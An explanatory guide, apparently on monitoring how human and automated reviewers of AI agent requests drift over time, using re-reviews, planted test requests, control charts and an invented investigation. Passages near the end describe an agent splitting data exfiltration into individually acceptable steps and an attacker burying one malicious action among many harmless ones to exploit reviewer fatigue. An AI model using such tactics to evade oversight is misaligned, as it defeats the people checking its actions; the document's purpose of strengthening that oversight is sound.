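Suppose the invented team's rejection rate has fallen from 8% to 6% by the ninth quarter. The current team re-reviews requests from the first quarter and rejects 6.5% of them. Because the requests are the same, changes in the team account for 1.5 percentage points of the fall, which leaves 0.5 points for safer requests. Three of the original reviewers still work there. They originally rejected 8% of the requests in their own sample and now reject 7.5% of the same requests. Changes in individual reviewers' judgment therefore explain only a small part of the 1.5 points, and newer reviewers probably account for most of the rest. A panel of outside experts rejects 7% of the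 old requests and 6.5% of the recent ones, which also suggests that requests have become slightly safer.

Current reviewers should receive the old requests in the same shares as their normal work, so that the result reflects the team's actual mix of reviewers. No one should receive a request they originally decided, except in the comparison that requires it. Original reviewers who stayed may differ from those who left. Someone who left soon after the first quarter could be especially useful because they never absorbed the team's later habits, although a year or two in another job may have changed their views in other ways.

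A fixed panel has its own standard, which may be stricter or more lenient than either team's. This does not affect the comparison between old and recent requests as long as the panel applies the same standard to both. Because a panel's standard also drifts over time, it should judge old and recent requests in the same sessions, in random order.

### How far human raters drift

The clearest evidence comes from *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014), which analysed ratings of 458 middle-school teachers over two years, made with a standard observation scheme called CLASS-S. Scores could change because the teaching changed or because the raters did, so the paper's statistical model estimated separate trends for the average quality of teaching, the average severity of the raters and the severity of each individual rater. Separating changes in teaching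 from changes in rater severity requires raters to score lessons from different dates in the same scoring period, because the two would be impossible to tell apart if raters scored every lesson on the day it took place.

Teaching quality changed little, but the raters' severity changed a great deal during their first days of scoring and kept drifting for nearly two years. The raters did not settle on a common standard, and in the model they appeared to grow further apart. Even so, drift explained less of the variation in scores than did raters' errors on particular lessons and lasting differences between raters.

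The early drift is a reason for an oversight team to give panel members practice requests before their judgements count. It also suggests leaving reviewers' first days out of the baseline, if the log is large enough. The size of these effects among reviewers of agent requests is unknown, because rating a lesson on many scales is quite different from approving a command.

Evidence from exams is more reassuring about the consequences of drift. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the exam-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, reports that essay scorers became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. But a student's result combines many marks, so small shifts partly cancel out, whereas an approved deletion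 goes ahead and later refusals don't offset it.

A loss of consistency may matter more than a change in severity. For a 2011 doctoral thesis, *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, Park followed the same raters month by month on a teacher certification test and a high-school writing test, and detected changes in their behaviour on both. In simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately the scores classified test-takers, but changes in raters' ability to tell better answers from worse ones had a greater effect. The less consistent reviewers in the earlier table have this kind of problem, which is a good reason to report both flip rates as well as the net change.

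### Replaying old requests through automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can re-review every request in the baseline, often within hours. The invented team could run all 13,000 first-quarter requests through each new version of its checker before using it, so there would be no sample to weight. If that costs too much and the team has to use a sample, all the earlier warnings apply. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that comparing two automated scoring engines raises the same statistical issues, even when the second is an improved version of the first.

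A replay needs everything the checker originally received, including its instructions, the preceding conversation and the contents of any files it read. If the checker looks up live information, such as a package's current reputation, the team has to save a copy at the time of the decision. Otherwise, if the replay produces a different decision, the team can't tell whether the checker or the information changed.

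Many checkers built on language models can give different answers to the same request, so the team should run the old version twice. Suppose that on its second run, the invented team's old checker changes 1% of its decisions, half of them in each direction. The new version changes 4%, with 3% going from rejection to approval and 1% the other way. The rejection rate falls by 2 points, or 260 requests, which is far more than the old version's inconsistency could produce. The team can then read the 390 newly approved requests and decide whether the new version should approve them.

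To catch slow drift, the comparison should always include the saved answers from both the first and latest versions. Saving answers immediately is worthwhile because a supplier may withdraw the old model.

If the organisation trains new versions of its checker on the decision log, they may reproduce the first quarter's decisions on the same requests while judging similar new ones more leniently. Keeping some of the baseline out of the training data avoids this. A checker with a memory or access to the log could also look up the earlier decision.

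Two versions can agree closely even when neither is good. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

### Hindsight, recognition and new knowledge

Most published advice on trend scoring concerns exam answers, which have no consequences for the marker to discover later. Old agent requests can have consequences, and knowing them can influence a reviewer's second judgement. If a reviewer knows that a deletion destroyed a customer's data, refusing the request seems the obvious decision, even if nothing in the request gave cause for concern.

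Knowing outcomes also affects the re-review of approved and refused requests unequally, because refused requests never ran and have no outcome. Most approved requests ended well, and a reviewer who knows this will tend to approve them again, which makes the team look more lenient. Knowing about a few notorious accidents has the opposite effect, so the team should leave those accidents out of the re-review or report them separately.

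Reviewers who remember a case may repeat the earlier decision to appear consistent, which hides drift. This is most likely when the original reviewers judge their own cases, but newcomers who learned the job by reading past approvals may recognise requests too. The team can keep the sample out of training material and ask reviewers afterwards which requests they recognised. If the flip rates differ between recognised and unrecognised requests, the rate for unrecognised ones is the better measure of drift. Reviewers are also more likely to recognise cases that are reused, so it helps to hold some in reserve.

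Sometimes a reviewer has a good reason to decide a past case differently. A package that nobody knew in the first quarter may since have passed a security check or turned out to contain malware. Asking reviewers to ignore what they have learned is unlikely to work, so it is more practical to ask for a short reason with each decision and to keep a dated list of relevant discoveries alongside the record of policy changes. NAEP staff similarly record every change to a question's scoring documents and review that history before the next round of scoring.

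Suppose the invented team re-reviews a sample of 200 old refusals and approves 100 of them, 40 more than it would expect without drift. Since the original decisions, the team has adopted the rule from the earlier example that lets agents install packages from an approved list. Such requests made up 5% of first-quarter refusals, so the sample contains about ten. Three of the ten would probably have been approved even without the rule, so it explains only about seven of the 40 extra approvals.

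The team can check such an estimate directly by giving reviewers the old policy for a random half of the cases and the current policy for the other half. The difference between the halves measures the effect of the written changes. If reviewers using the old policy are still more lenient than the original team was, the written changes can't explain that leniency, though experience or new facts might. Someone then has to read each request whose decision changed, starting with the most dangerous.

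## What approval rates cannot show, and how planted cases help

Re-reviewing old decisions reveals a change in the team's general standard, but it is a poor test of whether reviewers stop serious damage. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. If a reviewer wrongly approved a dangerous request and today's reviewers approve it again, the mistake shows up as agreement.

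A planted case is a test request that the organisation inserts into the reviewers' queue, already knowing the right answer. Planted cases measure the catch rate directly, even when real dangerous requests are rare.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In its August 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic reported an experiment that used planted cases. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

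Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance error in the 13.6% is about one percentage point. The decline is less certain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic did not report the size of each group or how it timed the swap. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the gap is due to differences between the testers who got that far and those who did not. The decline also happened within a session, not over months, so it suggests fatigue or habit, which a break might cure, and is not direct evidence that a team's standards drift.

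The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The experiment doesn't show which effect was larger.

Anthropic published these results while arguing for an automated alternative, in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. But these were clearly dangerous commands, the kind the classifier exists to block, so the comparison gives little idea of how testers or the classifier would handle subtler ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes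 changes to production systems.

### Millions of decisions or about 50 planted cases

Suppose a team's catch rate falls permanently from 17% to 5%, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. These figures borrow the size of the decline in the experiment only as an illustration. If nothing else changes, the rejection rate falls by:

0.001 × (0.17 − 0.05) = 0.00012, or 0.012 percentage points

At the 3% rejection rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's prompts, the new rate would be 2.988%. To detect such a fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, the team needs this many decisions:

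*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.03 × 0.97/0.00012² ≈ 12.5 million

The 1.645 is the number of standard errors that chance alone exceeds in one direction 5% of the time, and the additional 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detection. At 52,000 decisions a year, the invented team would need 240 years to collect enough decisions, assuming it knows its original rejection rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a baseline period, it needs 25 million decisions in each period.

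With planted cases, the team can test the fall from 17% to 5% itself. The two rates have different standard errors, so the formula includes both:

*n* ≈ ((1.645 × √(0.17 × 0.83) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95))/0.12)² ≈ 45

An exact binomial calculation gives roughly the same answer. With 45 planted cases and an alarm at three refusals or fewer, the chance of a false alarm is 4% and the chance of detecting the fall is 81%. Because refusals come in whole numbers, adding a few cases can make the test slightly worse. With 50 cases, the alarm must stay at three refusals to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, and the chance of detection drops to 76%. The chance of detection stays above 80% from 52 cases on, so 52 is a safer target. The invented team would reach that in a quarter by planting four cases a week. If the team also has to estimate the original catch rate from planted cases, it needs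 about 83 in each period.

The rarer dangerous requests are, the more ordinary decisions the team needs, while the number of planted cases it needs stays the same. If one request in 100 were dangerous, the change in the rejection rate would be ten times as large and the team would need a hundredth as many decisions. That would still be 125,000 decisions, or more than two years of the invented log.

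A collapse of oversight could also go unnoticed. Suppose reviewers once caught 90% of dangerous requests and now catch 10%, while one request in 1,000 is still dangerous. At 13,000 requests a quarter, they would go from approving about one dangerous request each quarter to approving about twelve. The rejection rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points. With a rejection rate of 3%, detecting that drop would take about 280,000 decisions, or more than five years.

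More data would not solve the problem, because these calculations assume that reviewers keep refusing the same share of harmless requests. Dangerous requests are so rare here that the rejection rate almost entirely measures needless refusals. When the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the invented team refuses about 1.6 fewer dangerous requests a quarter. If it also refuses one or two more harmless ones, the rejection rate would stay about the same.

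Separate charts for each risk class help, but not enough. Suppose that all the dangerous requests are in a class that makes up 2% of the total, so 5% of the class is dangerous, and that reviewers refuse 10% of the class. The same fall in the catch rate then lowers the class's rejection rate by 0.6 points. The team would need about 15,500 decisions to detect this, which would take 15 years at 20 such requests a week.

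### Running planted cases

Airports have used a version of this method for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally shows the screener an image of a fictitious weapon or bomb, either inside a fictitious bag or added to the image of a passenger's real bag. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version in force in the UK in January 2023, sets detailed rules for such systems. Most of these rules carry over to agent requests.

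| Airport rule | Equivalent for agent requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing tells the screener that a test image is coming | Planted requests arrive through the normal queue, in the normal format |
| Threats appear in varied positions in the image | The dangerous part is not always at the end of a command |
| A screener should not see the same whole-bag test image again within 12 months | Reviewers rarely, if ever, see the same planted case twice |
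| The image library is realistic and up to date | Cases match what the current agents do and the tools they use |
| Only authorised people can manage the system | Reviewers and agents cannot read the list of cases |
| The system keeps each screener's results for at least 12 months | The log records every planted case and the response to it |

To make a case realistic, the team can take a real agent session and change one command, so that the user's instructions and the earlier steps look genuine. It can then show colleagues a mix of planted and real requests and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If they do much better than chance, reviewers probably can too, and the catch rate measured with planted cases will be higher than the true one.

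The software must block a planted request after a reviewer approves it and before anything runs. A request that names an imaginary server would be harmless even without the block, but a careful reviewer might notice that the server doesn't exist. Somebody also needs to be available to call off an investigation, because a reviewer who sees an apparent attempt to steal customer data may rightly wake the security team.

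Each case needs a right answer that the people who wrote the policy agree on. If they disagree, a reviewer's approval is not a miss. The cases should still vary in difficulty. If every case is as blatant as wiping the main database, the catch rate may stay near 100% long after reviewers have begun to miss subtler dangers. With only obscure cases, the catch rate may start too low to fall much further.

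A change in the difficulty of planted cases can look like drift, just as a change in the mix of real requests can. If the invented team catches 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, cutting the share of easy cases from a half to a fifth lowers its catch rate from 60% to 42%. The surest protection is to write a large pool of cases at the start and assign them to quarters at random. The team will need new kinds of cases as the agents change, but it should add them as a separate series with its own starting point.

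At four planted cases a week, the hypothetical team needs 208 a year. Each of its ten reviewers would see only about 21 of them, so the team could show the same case to several reviewers. But reviewers talk, and once one has described a case to the others, it no longer tests them. If reviewers catch a reused case much more often the second time, the team should retire it.

Planted cases should carry a hidden mark so that the analyst can leave them out of the rejection rate. If reviewers rejected 80% of the four planted cases each week, including them would raise the invented team's rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

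Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted case could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining for the reviewer. This makes sense for blatant cases that an attentive reviewer would almost always catch. But a team with a catch rate of 17% misses about five cases out of six, and each miss would trigger one of these responses. Individual scores are also very rough, since each of the invented team's reviewers would see only about five planted cases a quarter.

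Automated checkers need to be tested on planted cases their developers have not seen, because the developers may fix only the cases they know about. Apollo Research withheld some of its attacks from Anthropic and used them to test the strengthened classifier. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

### How rarity changes judgement

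Planted cases make apparently dangerous requests less rare, and how rare they are affects how people judge. If the invented team added four planted cases a week to its one real dangerous request, the share of apparently dangerous requests would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 200.

Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray image. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people search poorly when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of missed targets in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

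Real dangers may be rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. A summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A danger that occurs once in 1,000 requests would belong to the second group. However, these figures may not apply to reading commands, which is a different task from searching a cluttered image.

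People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. On average, rarity made people demand considerably more evidence, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished and that the true effect is smaller. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

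A review team can look for these differences by comparing its rejection rate on planted cases with its rejection rate on real requests, nearly all of which are harmless. Suppose reviewers at first reject 80% of planted cases and 5% of harmless requests, and later reject only 60% of planted cases. Under the standard statistical model of these judgements, which assumes normal distributions, rejections of harmless requests would fall to about 1.3% if reviewers had only started demanding more evidence before refusing. They would rise to about 14.5% if reviewers had become worse at telling the two apart but no more inclined to approve. If reviewers had instead started approving a quarter of all requests unread, rejections of harmless requests would fall to 3.75%. Real changes will match these patterns less closely, and a change in the mix of requests can also shift the rejection rate on real requests.

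Other experiments found that people can become stricter when what they are looking for becomes rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants of the change or paid them to be consistent. In the experiment closest to an approval queue, participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

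The two lines of research predict opposite results for a team whose agents become safer. The visual-search studies suggest that reviewers will miss more of the remaining dangers. The work by Levari and colleagues suggests that reviewers will start refusing requests they once approved, which could keep the rejection rate level even though the requests have improved. When Levari and colleagues reversed the dot experiment by making blue dots more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. If agents make dangerous requests more often, reviewers might therefore loosen their standards unintentionally and accept borderline requests.

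Feedback seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026), Cox asked people to find a letter T among Ls. The 106 participants who got feedback after each answer missed more targets when targets were rare. Among the 98 who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, but they reported more targets that were not there. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift towards missing targets in studies that gave feedback after every answer. The effect that Levari and colleagues found is less consistent in applied tasks. In several of these, removing feedback merely stopped people from becoming more reluctant to report a target.

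Reviewers of agent requests hear mostly about their mistaken refusals. This feedback matches neither condition exactly, but it probably resembles steady confirmation that approving was right, so the visual-search results may be the better guide. No experiment seems to have tested this kind of feedback on agent requests.

Planted cases can help people find rare dangers, at least those that resemble the planted ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary searches. This raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%, and people found more of the ordinary targets. When there were two kinds of target but only one was planted, people got no better at finding the other. In a later eye-tracking experiment, people tended to look first at items resembling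 the most frequently planted target.

Evidence from airports supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at airports without it. The airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and the American performance data are classified. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

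A team therefore has to decide whether it wants planted cases mainly to measure reviewers or to improve them. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, and airport systems give it. But a measurement is easiest to interpret if the planting changes reviewers as little as possible, which favours planting few cases and giving feedback only in a summary at the end of the quarter. Either choice works for detecting drift if the team keeps it constant. If the invented team went from four cases a week to 20, or began to give feedback, that change alone might raise its catch rate, so the team should start a new baseline. If the team stopped planting cases, its real catch rate might fall, and it could no longer detect this.

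### Dangers outside the test

A high catch rate on planted cases applies only to the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of those kinds and 20% of all others, and real dangers are evenly divided between the two. The catch rate on planted cases is then 80%, while the true rate is 50%. The results from Becker and colleagues make such a gap likely, since frequent planting improves the catch rate for the planted kinds and may leave the rate for other kinds unchanged.

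Incidents, near misses and past refusals are good sources of new cases, and so are outsiders who have not seen the existing list. Two groups working separately can estimate how much both have overlooked. If each lists 20 kinds of danger and 10 appear on both lists, each group found half of what the other did. This suggests there are about 20 × 20/10 = 40 kinds in all, of which the groups together named 30. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the groups think independently, but people in the same trade tend to think of the same dangers, so the true number is probably higher.

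Planted cases also cannot test actions that bypass review, because they enter through the reviewers' queue. They cover only requests with an agreed answer, so detecting changes in how reviewers treat borderline requests depends on re-reviewing real cases.

Harm that arises only from a combination of requests is a harder problem. Suppose an agent may read up to 50 customer records at a time to answer support questions. It makes 200 such requests over two weeks, then asks to compress a folder, and later to copy a file to a partner's server. Each request may be acceptable by itself, and a reviewer can approve it without breaking policy, but together the requests send up to 10,000 customers' details outside the company. The catch rate has no meaning here, because calculating it requires labelling each request as either dangerous or harmless.

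A rotating team is unlikely to notice such a pattern. If five steps are assigned at random among ten reviewers, the chance that the same reviewer gets all five is one in 10,000. The problem comes from splitting the steps among reviewers, not from tired or lenient reviewers, and judging each request more strictly would mostly produce needless refusals.

The team can plant whole sequences instead of single requests, and record whether anyone objects before the last step. A five-step sequence takes up five places in the queue but yields only one result. Reviewers also need to see the agent's earlier actions, because otherwise they have no way to recognize the sequence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. That suits code edits, which a developer can undo, but it comes too late for data that has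 already left the company. For actions that cannot be undone, a fixed limit on the running total, such as the number of customer records an agent may read in a week, would stop the sequence even if no reviewer noticed it.

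## What to do when a chart signals

After an alarm, a team has to find out what changed, when it changed, and whether anybody decided that it should.

### The order of investigation

A sensible investigation goes from the cheapest checks to the most expensive:

1. Check the data, including any change in what the system logs.
2. Estimate when the shift began.
3. Compare risk classes and reviewers before and after that date.
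4. Re-review requests from both sides of it.
5. Decide whether the change was authorised, justified but unrecorded, or unwanted.

An investigation starts with the data because a recording error can look like a failure by staff. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital trust whose mortality ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. The ratio is actual deaths divided by the deaths expected from patients' risk, times 100. Actual deaths had hardly changed, but expected deaths had fallen, especially at one of the trust's two hospitals. Staff there had begun to record fewer diagnoses per patient, so patients looked healthier on paper than they probably were.

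An oversight team can plot refusals and reviewed requests separately before it studies the refusal rate. After an update, the approval tool might log some refusals under a new name, or count every file in a bulk request as a separate approval. Mohammed and Stevens point to a scheme in Queensland that starts with questions about the data and moves on to the quality of care only if the earlier answers justify it.

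A team should keep investigating after it finds one harmless explanation. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examines what followed alarms from charts that Imperial College London runs on deaths in English hospitals. The national regulator pursued 154 alarms from 2011 to 2013. Recording errors alone explained 14% of them and an unusual mix of patients 2%, while hospitals found care they could improve in 69%. Hospitals thought poor care might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%.

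The 69% may be too high, because the investigators knew about the alarm and were looking for faults, and nobody examined similar hospitals that had no alarm. A blind re-review that includes requests from a risk class with no alarm would give an oversight team that comparison.

These investigations were also slow. The warning letter went out a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold, and investigations that included case notes took a median of a year. Agents can make tens of thousands of requests in that time, so the team should add a temporary safeguard, such as a second reviewer for irreversible actions, on the day of the alarm.

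### Estimating when the shift began

A date for the change narrows the search for its cause to the policy changes, new staff and software releases around that time. It also shows which decisions to re-review. In 9 of the 140 case-note reviews that Cecil and colleagues found, the hospital had examined patients from outside the alarm period.

For a CUSUM, the usual estimate of when the shift began is the last time the total stood at zero. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, show that the CUSUM equals the plain sum of the weights, without resets, minus that sum's lowest value so far. The CUSUM is therefore at zero whenever the plain sum reaches a new low. The evidence for a shift that began on a given date is the rise in the plain sum since then, so it is largest when measured from the lowest point. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) identifies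 this date as the maximum likelihood estimate, the starting date that makes the observed data most probable.

The estimate can still be badly wrong. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* (Assareh and Mengersen, 2012) simulated heart operations in which patients' survival worsened abruptly after the 500th patient, with 100 runs for each size of change. It compared estimates from the last zero with those from a Bayesian method, which weighs all possible dates and sizes of change. The table gives the average estimated patient number, which would ideally be 500.

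| Odds of death multiplied by | Alarm | Last zero | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.73 | 542 | 458 | 486 |
| 2.02 | 692 | 524 | 527 |
| 1.41 | 1,139 | 904 | 662 |
| 1.16 | 2,773 | 2,426 | 1,748 |

The last zero comes slightly too early when the change is large, because the total may already have been above zero by chance when the change began. It comes far too late when the change is small, because the total keeps falling back to zero after the change. The Bayesian method does better with small changes and gives a range of likely dates, although in one of the paper's examples even the 80% range did not include the true date.

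When loosening is slow, the chart's estimated start date is even more likely to be too late, because a CUSUM tuned to a fall from 8% to 6% tends to return to zero until the rate is below 6.96%. The team should treat that date as the latest likely start and look for earlier signs in each risk class.

### An invented investigation from alarm to finding

Suppose the invented team runs this CUSUM with an alarm threshold of 8.2, and it signals in the eighth week of the fifth quarter. The total was last at zero about 9,000 decisions earlier, just before the end of the fourth quarter. Reviewers have since refused 599 requests, compared with about 720 expected at a refusal rate of 8%. The team's records contain no event near that date that could explain the drop in refusals.

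The analyst then compares the full fifth quarter with the first.

| Invented log | First quarter | Fifth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to delete files | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Deletions refused | 390 (30%) | 280 (21.5%) |
| Other requests | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| Other requests refused | 650 (5.6%) | 630 (5.4%) |
| All refusals | 1,040 (8%) | 910 (7%) |

She checks the data first and finds that an update in the third quarter made the approval tool log some refusals as "sent back". There were 20 of these in the fifth quarter, all for requests other than deletions, and counting them as refusals brings the total for those requests back to 650. The other 110 missing refusals are all deletions, a fall of about five times its standard error. When charted separately, refusals of deletions have been falling since the second quarter, so the date from the CUSUM was about eight months late.

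Next she compares the reviewers. Four of the ten have been there since the start, and they refuse 29% of deletions. The other six joined one or two at a time from the second quarter on and refuse 16.5%. The system assigns requests at random, so harder cases cannot explain the gap.

For the re-review, she draws 400 deletions at random from the first quarter, because a sample from just before the CUSUM's date would already contain most of the loosening. The original reviewers refused 120 of the 400, and the current team, judging them blind, refuses 88. It approves 46 that the original reviewers refused and refuses 14 that they approved. If standards had not changed, 46 and 14 should be about equal, but they differ by 32, which is roughly four standard errors. An outside panel judges the same 400 requests mixed with 400 from the fifth quarter and refuses 124 of the old ones and 120 of the new,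 so the requests have not become noticeably safer.

Finally, she reads the 46 newly approved requests. Thirty concern folders covered by a nightly backup that already existed in the first quarter, and the other 16 concern folders with no backup. The written policy tells reviewers to refuse all 46. An engineer had told a newcomer in an old chat message that deleting a backed-up folder was fine. Newcomers passed this advice on to each other and at some point left out the condition about backups.

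Nobody authorised the change. The people responsible for the policy agree that approving deletions of backed-up folders was justified but unrecorded, and that approving the others was unwanted. If the 46 are typical, nearly 40 of the 110 extra deletions each quarter are of folders that nobody can restore. The split is approximate because reviewers' ordinary disagreements would have produced some of the 46 anyway.

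### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the standard, with examples | Reviewers read the policy differently | Does not cure fatigue |
| Recalibrate reviewers together | Some reviewers have drifted away from the others | The group may settle on the lenient view |
| Reverse approvals still in force | Standing permissions or installed software still create risk | Cannot undo finished actions and may break current work |
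| Narrow the agent's permissions | Mistakes are irreversible, or review has proved unreliable | Blocks some legitimate work |
| Adopt the new standard openly | Evidence supports the looser practice | May excuse loosening that nobody would have chosen |

Examples should come in pairs just on either side of the limit, such as two nearly identical folder deletions where only one folder has a backup. In a recalibration session, reviewers should judge the same cases alone before discussing them, and the policy's owners should agree on the answers beforehand. Without agreed answers, six lenient newcomers could outvote four colleagues who still apply the original policy.

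The team in the invented example needs several of these responses. It first withdraws the agents' standing permissions to delete folders that have no backup, and blocks such deletions in the file system. These steps come first because they work immediately, while retraining takes weeks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits, which they call "bounded autonomy", partly because they leave reviewers more attention for decisions that need judgement. The team then writes the backup exception into its policy, has the approval tool show whether a backup exists, and recalibrates the reviewers.

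If an investigation finds that only safer requests or a logging error caused the signal, the reviewers need no retraining. People may still feel they have to act. In the English hospitals, 28 of the 48 investigations that identified no problem with care still ended with an action plan, but 17 of these involved recording errors, which the plans may have addressed.

### Who may approve a new baseline

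The reviewers whose decisions are in question should not approve a new baseline alone. They would be judging their own work, and a lenient standard would make their past decisions look acceptable. Even honest reviewers may know no other standard. The six newcomers in the invented team have never worked under the original standard, so if they voted on whether deletions without backups were acceptable, they would probably approve what they were already doing.

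They should still be heard, because they know which refusals are pointless and where the policy is unclear. But the decision should be made jointly by someone accountable for the damage if the standard is wrong, such as the owner of the storage system, and someone who gains nothing from faster approvals. Mitchell and colleagues call for "role separation", in which nobody oversees an agent whose approved output benefits them. For the same reason, the department that wants its agents to work faster should not make the decision.

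English hospitals investigated their own alarms, but the regulator's panel of clinicians and analysts read the results and could ask for more. Cecil and colleagues report that the standard of the hospitals' reviews varied hugely, which is a good reason to have someone else check them. A small company with no separate oversight staff could ask a colleague from another team to compare the proposed standard with the first written policy and the frozen cases. Whoever approves it should record it as a new version of the baseline and keep the old one.

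### Why more requests to people may not help

Sending more requests to human reviewers after an alarm adds protection only if they examine the extra requests without neglecting the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to show how sending more requests could instead reduce protection.

In the model, an automated guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

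*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they tire. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action through the 25th review, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th and is a fifth from the 65th on. The paper varies the threshold and counts the dangerous actions that get through, whether the guard allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

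| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, safety is greatest when well under 100% of requests are escalated, because routine requests use up attention that should go to dangerous ones. But capacity matters at least as much as the share escalated. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees every request misses 39%, while one with a capacity of 25 misses 42% even under the best arrangement. If the model is roughly right, a team with tired reviewers might gain as much from breaks or extra staff as from sending them fewer requests.

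This is a simulation on scored data, not a study of people. As the paper notes, the peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire steadily. The simulated reviewer never recovers, while real reviewers rest overnight. One author decided which actions were dangerous, and about two thirds of them were, a far higher share than in any ordinary log. The reviewers whose agreement on these actions was measured were language models playing three different characters, and they agreed only moderately. The percentages should not guide a real team, but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic's experiment with hired testers gives it some support.

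An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation where the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the attacker adds 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time when the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions, and by 250 it succeeds as often as under the stricter guard.

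*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists alternatives to having people approve every action, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts, editing a proposed action, and having the system flag irreversible steps. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand control back to a person, who can change an action's parameters before it runs. These designs may use people's attention better, but people can skim plans too, so the team should measure the catch rate before and after switching.

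### Gaming, surveillance and training on tired approvals

If reviewers know that managers expect a certain rejection rate, they can meet it by refusing harmless requests. Suppose the invented team starts refusing all kinds of requests 25% less often, so that its rejection rate falls to 6% and it approves 208 dangerous requests each quarter. A manager then asks for 8% again. If reviewers respond by raising their refusal rate for harmless requests from 3.75% to 5.8%, the overall rate returns to the chart's centre line, but the team refuses 260 more harmless requests each quarter and still approves 208 dangerous ones.

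Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this objection to monitoring and call it Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. The best protection is to use the rate only to start investigations and never as a target for individuals. Reviewers will find it harder to do well on planted cases and re-reviews by refusing requests at random, particularly if the team also counts how many harmless requests they reject. Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, since a reviewer who must clear 100 requests a day has a reason to approve them.

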